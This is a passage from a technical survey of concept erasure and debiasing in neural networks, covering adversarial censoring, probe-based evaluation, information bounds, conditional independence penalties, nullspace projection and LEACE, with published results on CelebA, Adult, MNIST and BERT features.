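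Even the probe results in the table understate how much information remained. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network to recognise the attribute, then a small network to convert the censored features into that network's features. Probes on the converted features identified 40.4% of the faces, up from 30.2%, and race in 59.4% of cases, up from 53.3%. The conversion receives only the censored features, so it cannot add information about a particular face and only makes the remaining information easier for a probe to use.

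An adversary also protects only the layer it is attached to. After Song and Shmatikov censored the last hidden layer of the face network, they reused an earlier layer to build a recogniser of individuals from a small dataset, and it was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch. Censoring the first layer prevented this reuse of that layer, but it lowered performance on the gender task by amounts ranging from 1.7 points at a weight of 0.5 to 45 points at a weight of 1.

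Training also cannot remove an attribute that does not vary in the data, because an adversary would have no differences to learn from. Gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race still produced features from which a probe could identify the race of new faces about 61% to 62% of the time, almost as often as after training on every race.

### Steadier training

These failures might reflect poor training more than a limit of the method. Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, tried to stabilise it. The method targets two familiar problems, the uninformative gradients of a weak adversary and the small gradients of a strong one. Dampening measures how much better than guessing the adversary is on the current batch:

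d = max(0, accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

where g is the accuracy of always guessing the batch's most common value. If g is 0.5 and the adversary is 80% accurate, d is 0.6. When d is near 0, the encoder almost ignores the adversary, which has time to improve. When d is near 1, the adversary almost stops learning and the encoder responds to it.

In stacking, Knobbout freezes an encoder that has removed some of the information, then trains another encoder on its output with a new round of censoring. The second encoder cannot recover information that the first one discarded.

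One experiment hid whether an MNIST digit was an 8, and the other hid whether a film review was positive. The networks had no task label and only had to preserve enough information to reconstruct the input. Knobbout trained new probes on separate data and repeated each experiment ten times.

| Method | MNIST, linear probe | MNIST, nonlinear probe | Reviews, linear probe | Reviews, nonlinear probe |
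|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| No adversary | 96% | 99% | 79% | 81% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 93% | 95% | 68% | 69% |
| Dampening, one encoder | 91% | 98% | 58% | 61% |
| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 91% | 93% | 53% | 53% |

The gain on reviews is large, so better training can clearly remove more information. The results also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 12. Reconstruction was better than with ordinary adversarial training too, though each extra encoder made it worse. On MNIST the improvement was small. The strength of the probe matters, because in the row for one encoder a linear probe barely beat guessing, while a nonlinear one was 98% accurate.

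### Stronger probes in 2026

Recent tests use several kinds of probe. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report the highest accuracy among their nonlinear probes. On features from the language model BERT, fine-tuned for each task, a probe could still predict race or gender with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method had been applied. The methods they compared included adversarial training.

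In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) used probes with five hidden layers, restarted three times. They warn that the single-layer probes common in earlier work understate what remains. They tested their method, which has no adversary, on the tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had used for race. In the mention task, a four-layer network identified race with 52.9% accuracy, while a support vector machine reached 56.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3%, so a more elaborate probe is evidently not always stronger.

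They also tested independence without a probe. They computed a kernel measure of dependence between features and race, then recomputed it 500 times with the race labels shuffled. If the value with the real labels is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the features and race are not independent. After removal, the test never detected dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets, but it did in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. A small test set can therefore make removal look complete when it isn't.

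### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network relies on the attribute. The retrained last layer that Kirichenko and colleagues studied did not use colour information that was still in the features. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that the more strongly training pushed language models towards unbiased predictions, the more bias their features encoded.

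The opposite can also happen. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, 1 for a seven and −1 for a zero, and adds 0.3 if the digit is red or subtracts 0.3 if it is blue. The four combinations give 1.3, 0.7, −0.7 and −1.3. If they are equally common, logistic regression predicts colour with only 50% accuracy. Yet colour can still decide the answer when a digit is hard to read. If a blurred seven contributes only 0.2 instead of 1, the output for a blurred blue seven is −0.1, and the network classifies it as a zero.

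A nonlinear probe would recover the colour from these four numbers every time, and so would two linear probes, one trained on sevens and the other on zeros. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses both checks and reports that low linear leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within each class. The methods that guarantee protection against linear probes do not rule out this kind of use.

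Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that probes are misleading even when the attribute is easy to read. A common training objective places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose the nearest red digit has a colour feature of 1 and a shape feature of 0.5, and the nearest blue digit has −1 and −0.5. A boundary based on colour alone is 1 away from each. Tilting it to use shape as well increases the distance to about 1.12, so the probe uses shape although colour alone would be perfectly accurate. An adversary with the same flaw can push the encoder to remove useful shape information.

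They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that an encoder that retains the attribute can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that removes it, and do better on the main task. Training may therefore produce the encoder that retains the attribute. A probe's accuracy is also ambiguous when label and attribute correlate. If they agree in 80% of examples, a probe can still predict the attribute with 80% accuracy from features that reveal only the label. This objection applies less to Elazar and Goldberg's main results, because their data were balanced.

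To measure use directly, Kumar and colleagues compare accuracy on bias-conflicting examples with that of a clean network, trained on data in which the attribute has only one value:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|

A network with 60% accuracy scores 0.25 if a clean one has 80%. In one experiment, the task was to recognise contradictions between sentences, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. On two Twitter datasets it made no significant difference, and in another experiment it caused an initially clean network to start using the attribute.

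The most direct test is to change the attribute in the input and see whether the prediction changes. Kumar and colleagues could do this with artificial sentences, where the results correlated strongly with the spuriousness score (0.83). Recolouring a digit is easy, but changing the race of a tweet's author without changing anything else is difficult.

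## How strong a bias can be removed

Earlier work on Kim and colleagues' coloured digits stopped at a colour variance of 0.02. Li and colleagues extended the experiment to 0, where the bias is strongest, in steps of 0.001. They trained each network 15 times and compared four methods with ordinary training.

Each method's *breaking point* was the largest variance at which a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the method was better than ordinary training. The table's last column gives the share of ones and threes that a classifier using only colour would confuse at that variance, calculated in the same simplified way as before.

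| Method | Breaking point | Standard deviation, on a scale to 255 | Ones and threes confused by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartaglione and colleagues | 0.012 | 28 | 15% |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.009 | 24 | 12% |
| Ragonesi and colleagues | 0.007 | 21 | 9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.002 | 11 | 0.6% |

At zero variance, all four methods performed close to chance. Three of them had already failed at higher variance, where colour still left real doubt about some digits. Those training images contained some evidence that shape is more reliable than colour, but apparently too little for the three methods to use.

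### What independence costs

Li and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any features Z, label Y and attribute A:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A)

H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known, so it is small when the bias is strong. The proof takes two lines with the chain rule, which splits the information about two quantities into the information about one and whatever the other adds:

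I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A)

I(Z;Y|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|Z,A) ≤ H(Y|A)

The first line holds because the features carry at least as much information about digit and colour together as about the digit alone. The second holds because entropy is never negative. If the features carry no information about colour, I(Z;A) is 0, and their information about the digit is at most the uncertainty that remains once the colour is known.

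In the earlier example where 99% of digits have their class's colour, H(Y|A) is about 0.11 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for H(Y). Features that are independent of colour can therefore carry at most 0.11 bits about the digit.

A prediction that is independent of colour can be at most 11% accurate. It matches the digit assigned to the image's colour only 10% of the time, so correct predictions on bias-aligned examples can contribute at most 10 percentage points. Getting every bias-conflicting example right would add one more.

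In the training set, the digit predicts the colour with 99% accuracy, so features that identify every digit by its shape also carry 3.21 bits of information about colour and are far from independent of it. On randomly coloured test digits, the same features carry no information about colour. Full independence is the wrong target on such training data because it rules out the network we want, which identifies digits by shape.

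The next table compares three encoders on the training set. One outputs only the colour, one outputs only the digit, as read from its shape, and one outputs the same vector for every image. All values are in bits.

| Encoder output | Information about the digit | Information about colour | Information about colour once the digit is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3.21 | 3.32 | 0.11 |
| Shape | 3.32 | 3.21 | 0 |
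| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose training minimizes the task loss plus λ I(Z;A), and each encoder has the best possible task head. The total loss is then 0.11 + 3.32λ for the colour encoder, 3.21λ for the shape encoder and 3.32 for the constant encoder. Shape always has a lower loss than colour, and the penalty correctly favours it. But once λ exceeds about 1.03, the constant encoder has the lowest loss, although it discards all information about the digit.

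Li and colleagues' bound, which they use to explain why accuracy falls as the bias gets stronger, can only be part of the explanation. The bound applies to one distribution at a time, and they measured accuracy on test digits with random colours, where H(Y|A) is the full 3.32 bits. A network that used only shape would satisfy the bound at every variance and still score about 99%. The bound does show that a strong enough penalty on colour information will also penalize shape.

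The loss of label information is specific to labels that correlate with the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that features meant for any later task can carry at most H(X|A) bits about the input X if they contain no information about the attribute A. This is I(X;A) bits less than the input contains, which is at most one bit for an attribute with two equally common values. When this limit can be reached, which is not always possible, erasing such an attribute removes very little of the information in an image. But if a yes-or-no label always matches the attribute, losing that one bit removes all information about the label.

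### Faces and census records without counterexamples

To test the limit on real data, Li and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with sex as the attribute to remove. CelebA's training set has 22,880 photographs of blond women, 71,629 of other women, 1,387 of blond men and 66,874 of other men, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). Li and colleagues kept only the blond women and the men without blond hair, leaving 89,754 photographs where sex perfectly predicted hair colour.

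They did the same with the Adult census records, where the label was high or low income. Sex again determined the label completely in the 7,076 training records. They tested six existing methods, including those of Kim, Nam, Tartaglione and Zhu and their colleagues, on both datasets. The balanced test sets contained equal numbers of each combination of label and sex.

| Training | CelebA, balanced | CelebA, conflicting only | Adult, balanced | Adult, conflicting only |
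|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 33.9% | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 64.8% | 29.7% | 50.1% | 0.4% |
| Range of the other five methods | 63.2–66.8% | 29.1–33.9% | 50.3–50.8% | 0.5–1.4% |

No method clearly beat ordinary training. The best one on CelebA was 0.7 percentage points ahead on the balanced set and no better on the conflicting photographs. On Adult, all the networks almost always followed the rule "men earn more", possibly because sex is easier to read from a census record than from a face.

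The features also kept nearly all the information about sex. On CelebA, the estimate was 0.82 bits for ordinary training and between 0.79 and 0.82 bits for the six methods (converted from nats, at 1.44 bits per nat). Sex has an entropy of 0.82 bits in this training set, so the ordinary network's features revealed it completely. That alone does not show that the network used sex to recognise hair, because features that identified blond hair perfectly would have given the same estimate. The low accuracy on conflicting photographs is better evidence that it did. Li and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and removal in these results, but for several methods the differences in information are smaller than the variation between runs.

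Li and colleagues then put conflicting examples back in stages. The methods began to remove information about sex, and to outperform ordinary training, only when the bias had weakened past a breaking point. They suggest that until then, removing this information competes with learning the task, and the task loss dominates because it has more weight.

Perfect correlations may be less common in practice than these experiments imply. In the full CelebA training set, sex provides only about 0.08 of the 0.61 bits needed to know whether someone is blond. Li and colleagues also point to heavy make-up, which 66% of the women in CelebA wear and 0.28% of the men. Even for make-up, sex provides about 0.41 of the 0.96 bits needed. Their warning applies best to small datasets, where a few missing examples can leave an attribute and a label almost perfectly correlated.

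### Independence given the label

If full independence penalizes shape, one remedy is to ask for independence only among examples with the same label. This is the condition behind the equalized-odds adversaries described earlier. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Coditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argued that it also suits spurious correlations. Their loss is

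Lₜ + β I(Z;A|Y)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the table of three encoders, this penalty is 0.11 bits for colour and 0 for shape, so training has nothing to gain by discarding shape.

Their proof assumes that a signal S, such as an animal's shape, determines the label, and that the way people collected the training data made the attribute depend on S. In the linear case,

Y = ζS and A = α₁S + α₂B

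where B is independent of S. The ideal classifier recovers S from the image and outputs ζS. Its covariance with the attribute is ζα₁ times the variance of S, which is not zero on biased data, so a penalty on ordinary dependence counts against it. But its output always equals the label. Among examples with the same label the output is constant, and a constant is independent of everything.

Reimers and colleagues tried three ways of measuring conditional dependence in each batch. The first estimates I(Z;A|Y) from smoothed densities, and the second uses a kernel measure. The third trains two networks to find the functions of the features and the attribute that correlate most strongly after accounting for the label. Only the third has an adversary in the usual sense.

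The first experiment used 600 tiny images of crosses and squares. All the training crosses were green and all the training squares violet, with some noise in the hue, while in the test images colour was independent of shape. A second version reversed the roles, making colour the label and shape the bias. The table gives average test accuracy over 100 runs.

| Method | Label is shape | Label is colour |
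|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, adversary without the label | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, adversary with the label | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Density estimate, unconditional | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Density estimate, conditional | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Kernel measure, unconditional | 74.4% | 59.0% |
| Kernel measure, conditional | 84.6% | 86.8% |
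| Trained networks, conditional | 85.4% | 86.7% |

Conditioning on the label improved both the density estimate and the kernel measure, in one case by 28 points. The rest of each method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that conditioning helps. But Reimers and colleagues group Zhang's label-aware adversary with the methods that ignore the label, although it is designed to produce the same conditional independence. That adversary did worse than ordinary training in both set-ups, so the way a method measures dependence must matter too.

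The penalty helped even when colour and shape coincided. Reimers and colleagues used each image's average hue as the attribute. This varies slightly among the crosses and among the squares, so the penalty could discourage the network from responding to small changes in hue, which probably made it less reliant on hue in general. If the attribute were simply "green" or "violet", it would not vary within a class, and I(Z;A|Y) would be 0 for every encoder. The researchers also chose the settings with an unbiased validation set, which someone with only a fully biased dataset would not have. The penalties reduced the dependence on colour but did not eliminate it. When the label was shape, none of the 300 networks trained with the three penalties passed a statistical test for equalized odds.

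Using real photographs of cats and dogs, Reimers and colleagues varied the share of dogs with dark fur and gave the same share of cats light fur. They treated the label and the fur color as binary variables. Each training set had 2,469 images, and the network started from random weights. The next table gives the average accuracy over three runs on a balanced test set.

| Dogs with dark fur | Ordinary training | Kernel measure, unconditional | Kernel measure, conditional |
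|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

The conditional version beat the unconditional one at every level of bias, by up to 4.2 points, but it beat ordinary training by at most 1.8 points. Most of its advantage over the unconditional version thus came from avoiding the damage that the unconditional penalty did. At 0% and 100%, where fur colour determined the label, the conditional version made no clear difference.

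That result supports the earlier suggestion that pretraining explains much of Kim and colleagues' large gains on dogs and cats. Without pretraining, no debiasing method in this experiment gained even half a point at either extreme, although Reimers and colleagues did not test Kim's method here.

Conditioning has a limit of its own, which follows from the same reasoning as Li's bound:

I(Z;A|Y) ≤ H(A|Y)

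In the 99% dataset, H(A|Y) is 0.11 bits. Each class has about 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. About 50 of these have an unusual colour, which leaves five or six images for each of the nine unusual colours. Only about one in three batches of 32 images contains a bias-conflicting digit. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) describes the general problem that conditioning on the label splits the data, so checking independence requires large samples.

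Whether to condition on the label depends on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied predictors whose output never changes when only the attribute changes. If the label causes the input, the output of such a predictor must be independent of the attribute given the label. The label causes the input in film reviews, where the reviewer's opinion shapes the text, and in handwritten digits.

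The required condition differs when the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. If book buyers write more cheerful reviews and also vote more generously, cheerfulness and votes correlate because of product type, and the prediction must be fully independent of cheerfulness. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information or fail to make the predictions invariant.

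Even the right conditional independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that satisfying the condition implies nothing about how close a predictor is to being counterfactually invariant. For example, the rule "red means zero" satisfies conditional independence on the all-red-zeros dataset, but recolouring a digit changes the rule's answer.

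### Generating the missing examples

One method seems to succeed where the bound suggests it can't. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) reports 98.82% accuracy on test digits with other background colours, after training on digits whose background colour always matched the class. When the digits themselves were coloured, accuracy was 98.86%. An earlier method, ReBias, scored 88.1% on coloured backgrounds when 99% of the training images followed the pattern, and only 22.7% when 99.9% did.

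The method creates new training images in which colour no longer reveals the digit:

1. Train an autoencoder to compress each image into a grid of codes from a fixed list, and to rebuild the image from them.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the digit from the codes. With only one hidden layer, it should learn the easiest signal, which is colour.
3. Change the codes step by step to make the small classifier as uncertain as possible, replacing them after each step with the nearest codes on the list.
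4. Rebuild an image from the changed codes, keep its original label, and train a larger classifier on the resulting images.

The adversary here changes the training data instead of the encoder's features. In the rebuilt images, a zero may have any of several colours, so H(Y|A) is no longer 0 and the bound permits accurate features that ignore colour. The result is also consistent with the bound on the original images, where a classifier that identifies digits by shape still carries 3.32 bits about colour because each digit has its own colour.

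The training images alone do not specify that the method should change colour and keep shape. Darlow and colleagues assume that the bias is easier to learn than the signal. They illustrate this by marking each digit's class with a single pixel in the top row. At first, the gradients were stronger over the rest of the image, but after about 230 training steps the gradients at the marked pixels dominated, and the trained network performed no better than chance on the test set.

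The method relies entirely on the assumption to choose between the two signals. Suppose someone wanted to recognise colours and used the same images, but labelled every red zero "red". The training data would be identical except for the class names. The method would again scramble the colours, but now this would destroy the signal and keep the bias. Nam and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary training works well in that case, so using this method without knowing which signal is easier could do real harm.

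Ordinary training scored 0.00% on the coloured backgrounds, but a network that reads only colour should get about 10% right if the test colours are random. The test set therefore probably contained no digits in their training colours, which still breaks the correlation but makes the comparison with other papers less direct. The number of steps also matters. Darlow and colleagues used 20 for coloured backgrounds but only 7 for coloured digits, and even 7 steps began to distort some shapes, especially the nines.

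Their results were much weaker on small photographs of ten classes of objects, each class with its own kind of corruption, such as snow, pixelation or low contrast. Accuracy rose from 12.16% to 39.93%. Some of these corruptions destroy detail, so no change to the codes can recover the original picture. The rebuilt images were also blurry. A method that generates counterexamples works only as well as it can alter the bias and leave everything else intact, which is much easier for a coloured background than for a real scene.

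### Finding them elsewhere

The missing variation can also come from other data. In *SABAF*, a follow-up to their work on the bound, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) argue that developers cannot remove a perfect bias without access to some distribution in which the attribute does not fully determine the label. The condition as stated is easy to meet, because such a distribution nearly always exists in theory. In practice, developers need samples from it or an assumption that can replace them.

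The method needs attribute labels for the extra samples but no task labels. It trains a filter that turns an image into a similar one without the attribute. An encoder compresses a face, and a decoder rebuilds it from the compressed features and a separate label for sex. Training discourages the features from carrying information about sex. The filter can then give the decoder a neutral value instead of the real label, while another network checks that the result still looks like a face. An ordinary classifier then learns to recognise blond hair from the filtered photographs.

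The filter was no better than the other methods when trained only on the fully biased CelebA set, with 66.3% accuracy on the balanced test. Adding photographs from another collection of faces, FFHQ, raised this to 71.5%. Accuracy on bias-conflicting photographs rose from 32.2% to 47.2%, still slightly below the 50% that guessing would give. Synthetic faces worked about equally well. On Adult, Li and colleagues added the original balanced records without their income labels, and balanced accuracy rose from 50.1% to 74.9%.

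More data of this kind helps only if it varies in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. If the spurious features behave the same way in every environment, it can be impossible to identify the right features even with unlimited data. When the environments differ, the number of examples needed in one version of their linear model is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much they differ. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, and a few diverse environments can help more than many similar ones.

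Zhou and colleagues also constructed cases where the data suffice but no efficient algorithm can find the right features, assuming a related search problem is as hard as they suppose. In such cases, training can fail to use counterexamples even when there are enough of them. These are worst cases, though, and ordinary image datasets may not be this difficult.

### When the groups really differ

In the digit experiments, the correlation between colour and digit disappears at test time, so ignoring colour does not reduce accuracy. But a protected attribute can remain correlated with the true label wherever the model is used, and then Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the groups' error rates applies.

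The proof is short. Within each group, the rate of positive predictions cannot differ from the true rate by more than the error rate, because every unit of difference requires at least one wrong prediction. Going from the men's true rate to their predicted rate, then to the women's predicted rate and finally to the women's true rate gives

difference in true rates ≤ men's error + parity gap + women's error

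or, rearranged,

men's error + women's error ≥ difference in true rates − parity gap

In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so if a model has a parity gap of 0, its error rates for men and women must sum to at least 19.7 percentage points. A model could reach this minimum by predicting every man's income correctly and labelling 31.0% of women as high earners, including the 11.3% who are. It would mislabel the other 19.7% of women. Women make up 32.7% of the records, so the overall error would be 6.4%. If the model made all its mistakes on men instead, the overall error would be 13.3%.

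Zhao and Gordon showed that the bound is tight by constructing a randomized classifier that reaches it, starting from the best possible unfair classifiers. They also extended the bound to attributes with more than two values, where it has no simple formula but a computer can calculate it.

They then trained a network on Adult with an adversary on its last hidden layer. The table shows how the results changed with the adversary's weight. The sum of errors is the error rate for men plus the error rate for women, and the minimum is the formula's value for the observed parity gap. All values except the weights are in percentage points.

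| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Parity gap | Sum of errors | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 |

The rising errors are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but its bound did not require errors to rise, because the ordinary network's errors already summed to 27.5 points, more than the 19.7 required for perfect parity. Up to a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the parity gap while overall accuracy fell by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4, so most of that last loss came from the training method rather than a conflict between parity and accuracy.

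## Removal without an adversary

In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the highest adversarial weight lowered accuracy without narrowing the parity gap much further. A more direct method might avoid that loss of accuracy. Some alternatives calculate which part of the features to delete, some penalize a measure of dependence, and others change how the network uses its training examples.

### Deleting directions

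Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed *iterative nullspace projection*, which edits the features of a network that has already finished training. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing. If w is the classifier's weight vector, one deletion is

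z′ = z − w (w·z) / (w·w)

After removal, the classifier gives every example the same score. The method needs attribute labels but no task labels, and it does not train two networks against each other.

One test of the method used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Before removal, a linear classifier could separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Learning the directions from data worked better than having people choose them. Deleting ten learned directions lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

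Repeated deletion can also destroy useful information. Let shape s and colour c be independent, each +1 or −1, and suppose an encoder outputs two features:

z = (c + s, s)

The first feature minus the second is the colour c, so a linear classifier with weights (1, −1) recovers colour perfectly. Deleting that direction leaves (s + c/2, s + c/2), which still contains some information about colour. A second round deletes the only remaining direction and leaves (0, 0), which removes the shape s as well.

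### Erasing with one calculation

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average features. Beating it means having a lower average loss, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. The "if" direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every example sat at its group's average. If those averages are equal, all the examples would sit at the same point, and the classifier could only make a constant guess.

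An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the features among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant):

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the average feature vector. The matrix W whitens the features, which means that it makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened features covary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For an attribute with two values, the formula simplifies to

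r(z) = z − k (kᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)) / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and k is their covariance with the attribute.

In the example, μ is zero, k is (1, 0), and Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The fraction equals z₁ − z₂, which is c. LEACE therefore subtracts (c, 0) and returns (s, s), which removes the colour and keeps the shape.

A simpler method, mean projection, deletes the direction between the two group averages. In the example it returns (0, s), which also removes colour but changes the features twice as much in mean squared distance. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one such projection protected word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and changed the similarities between other words less, but nullspace projection scored better on a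 test of stereotyped associations.

The difference in damage is larger with more groups. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's features, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from the BERT features that a classifier used to predict people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased features, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The new classifier evidently used other signals that favoured one gender within a profession.

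This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns averages over the whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this global protection from protection within each task class. For example, a feature equal to c × s averages zero for both colours, so LEACE does not remove it, even though it equals the colour among digits with s = 1. Ravfogel and colleagues had tried to address this problem by training each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. On BERT features, their method reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

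The theorem also does not cover the accuracy of a decision with a cut-off. In the earlier example where women have a feature of 0 or 1 and men have 0.5, the averages are already equal, but the rule "above 0.75 means woman" is still right for half the women and all the men, or 75% of people if the groups are the same size.

Nonlinear classifiers are a bigger gap in the protection. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to close it by training a nonlinear probe and moving each feature vector towards the boundary where the probe is undecided:

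z′ = z − f(z) ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖²

Here f is the log-odds the probe assigns to one attribute value. The method repeats this step with new probes. Unlike nullspace projection, it does not use up dimensions, but it has the main weakness of an adversary, because success against one series of probes does not guarantee success against the next. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the features, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

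Linear erasure can remove information from every layer of a network, which an adversary on the last layer cannot do. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from several language models one layer at a time, recalculating the eraser after each change. In LLaMA 30B, this raised the loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.62, so the model had clearly relied on part-of-speech information.

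### Penalizing dependence

A dependence penalty trains the whole network but replaces the adversary with a formula, as the Variational Fair Autoencoder did in 2015. It needs attribute labels during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, apply such a penalty to the predictions of two groups:

D = log K₀₀ + log K₁₁ − 2 log K₀₁

K₀₀ and K₁₁ are the average similarities within each group, and K₀₁ is the average similarity between groups. Maximum mean discrepancy combines the same three averages without logarithms. The logarithms make D depend on the angle between the groups' average kernel features instead of the distance between them, so D is less sensitive to differences in scale. For the women at 0 or 1 and the men at 0.5, D is about 0.12.

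Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, penalize the features instead, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence. They also give the unwanted information somewhere to go. Each feature belongs either to a "fair" part, which the task head uses, or to a "sensitive" part, which it ignores. The assignment depends on

b = V_A / (V_Y + V_A)

where V_Y is the feature's variance within task classes and V_A its variance within attribute groups. A feature that is nearly constant within each class but varies among women and among men has a b close to 1. Features with b above 0.5 go to the fair part. Training reduces the dependence between the fair part and the attribute, and increases it for the sensitive part.

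Both teams compared their methods with adversarial debiasing on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs for Liu and colleagues and five for Shkabrii and colleagues. The first team measured performance as accuracy and the second as average precision, so rows are comparable only within a study. The opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates. All values are percentages or percentage points.

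| Study and method | Performance | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu: ordinary training | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Liu: adversary | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Liu: penalty on the parity gap | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Liu: Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
| Shkabrii: ordinary training | 76.7 ± 0.5 | 19.4 ± 0.6 | 9.3 ± 2.0 |
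| Shkabrii: adversary | 72.8 ± 2.6 | 6.1 ± 5.7 | 21.8 ± 9.5 |
| Shkabrii: HSIC on predictions | 73.0 ± 0.4 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 27.8 ± 1.7 |
| Shkabrii: FAIRSPLIT | 72.9 ± 0.9 | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 8.2 ± 4.1 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the adversary lowered accuracy by four points and left the average parity gap almost unchanged. This result is suspiciously poor, because Zhao and Gordon's adversary removed most of the gap on the same data with little loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried ten adversarial weights between 0.5 and 3.5, but fifteen weights between 0.000001 and 150 for their own penalty, so the adversary may have been poorly tuned. The large variation between adversarial runs is more convincing evidence against adversaries, because it appears in both studies. Penalties seem much more reliable than adversaries, but these results don't establish that they outperform a well-trained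 adversary.

Performance fell more on photographs, where the task was to predict whether annotators had called a celebrity attractive, with gender again the protected attribute. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty cut the parity gap from 51.7 to 1.0 points, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.1%. FAIRSPLIT reduced the gap less, from 52.8 to 18.3 points, and average precision fell from 84.5% to 80.4%.

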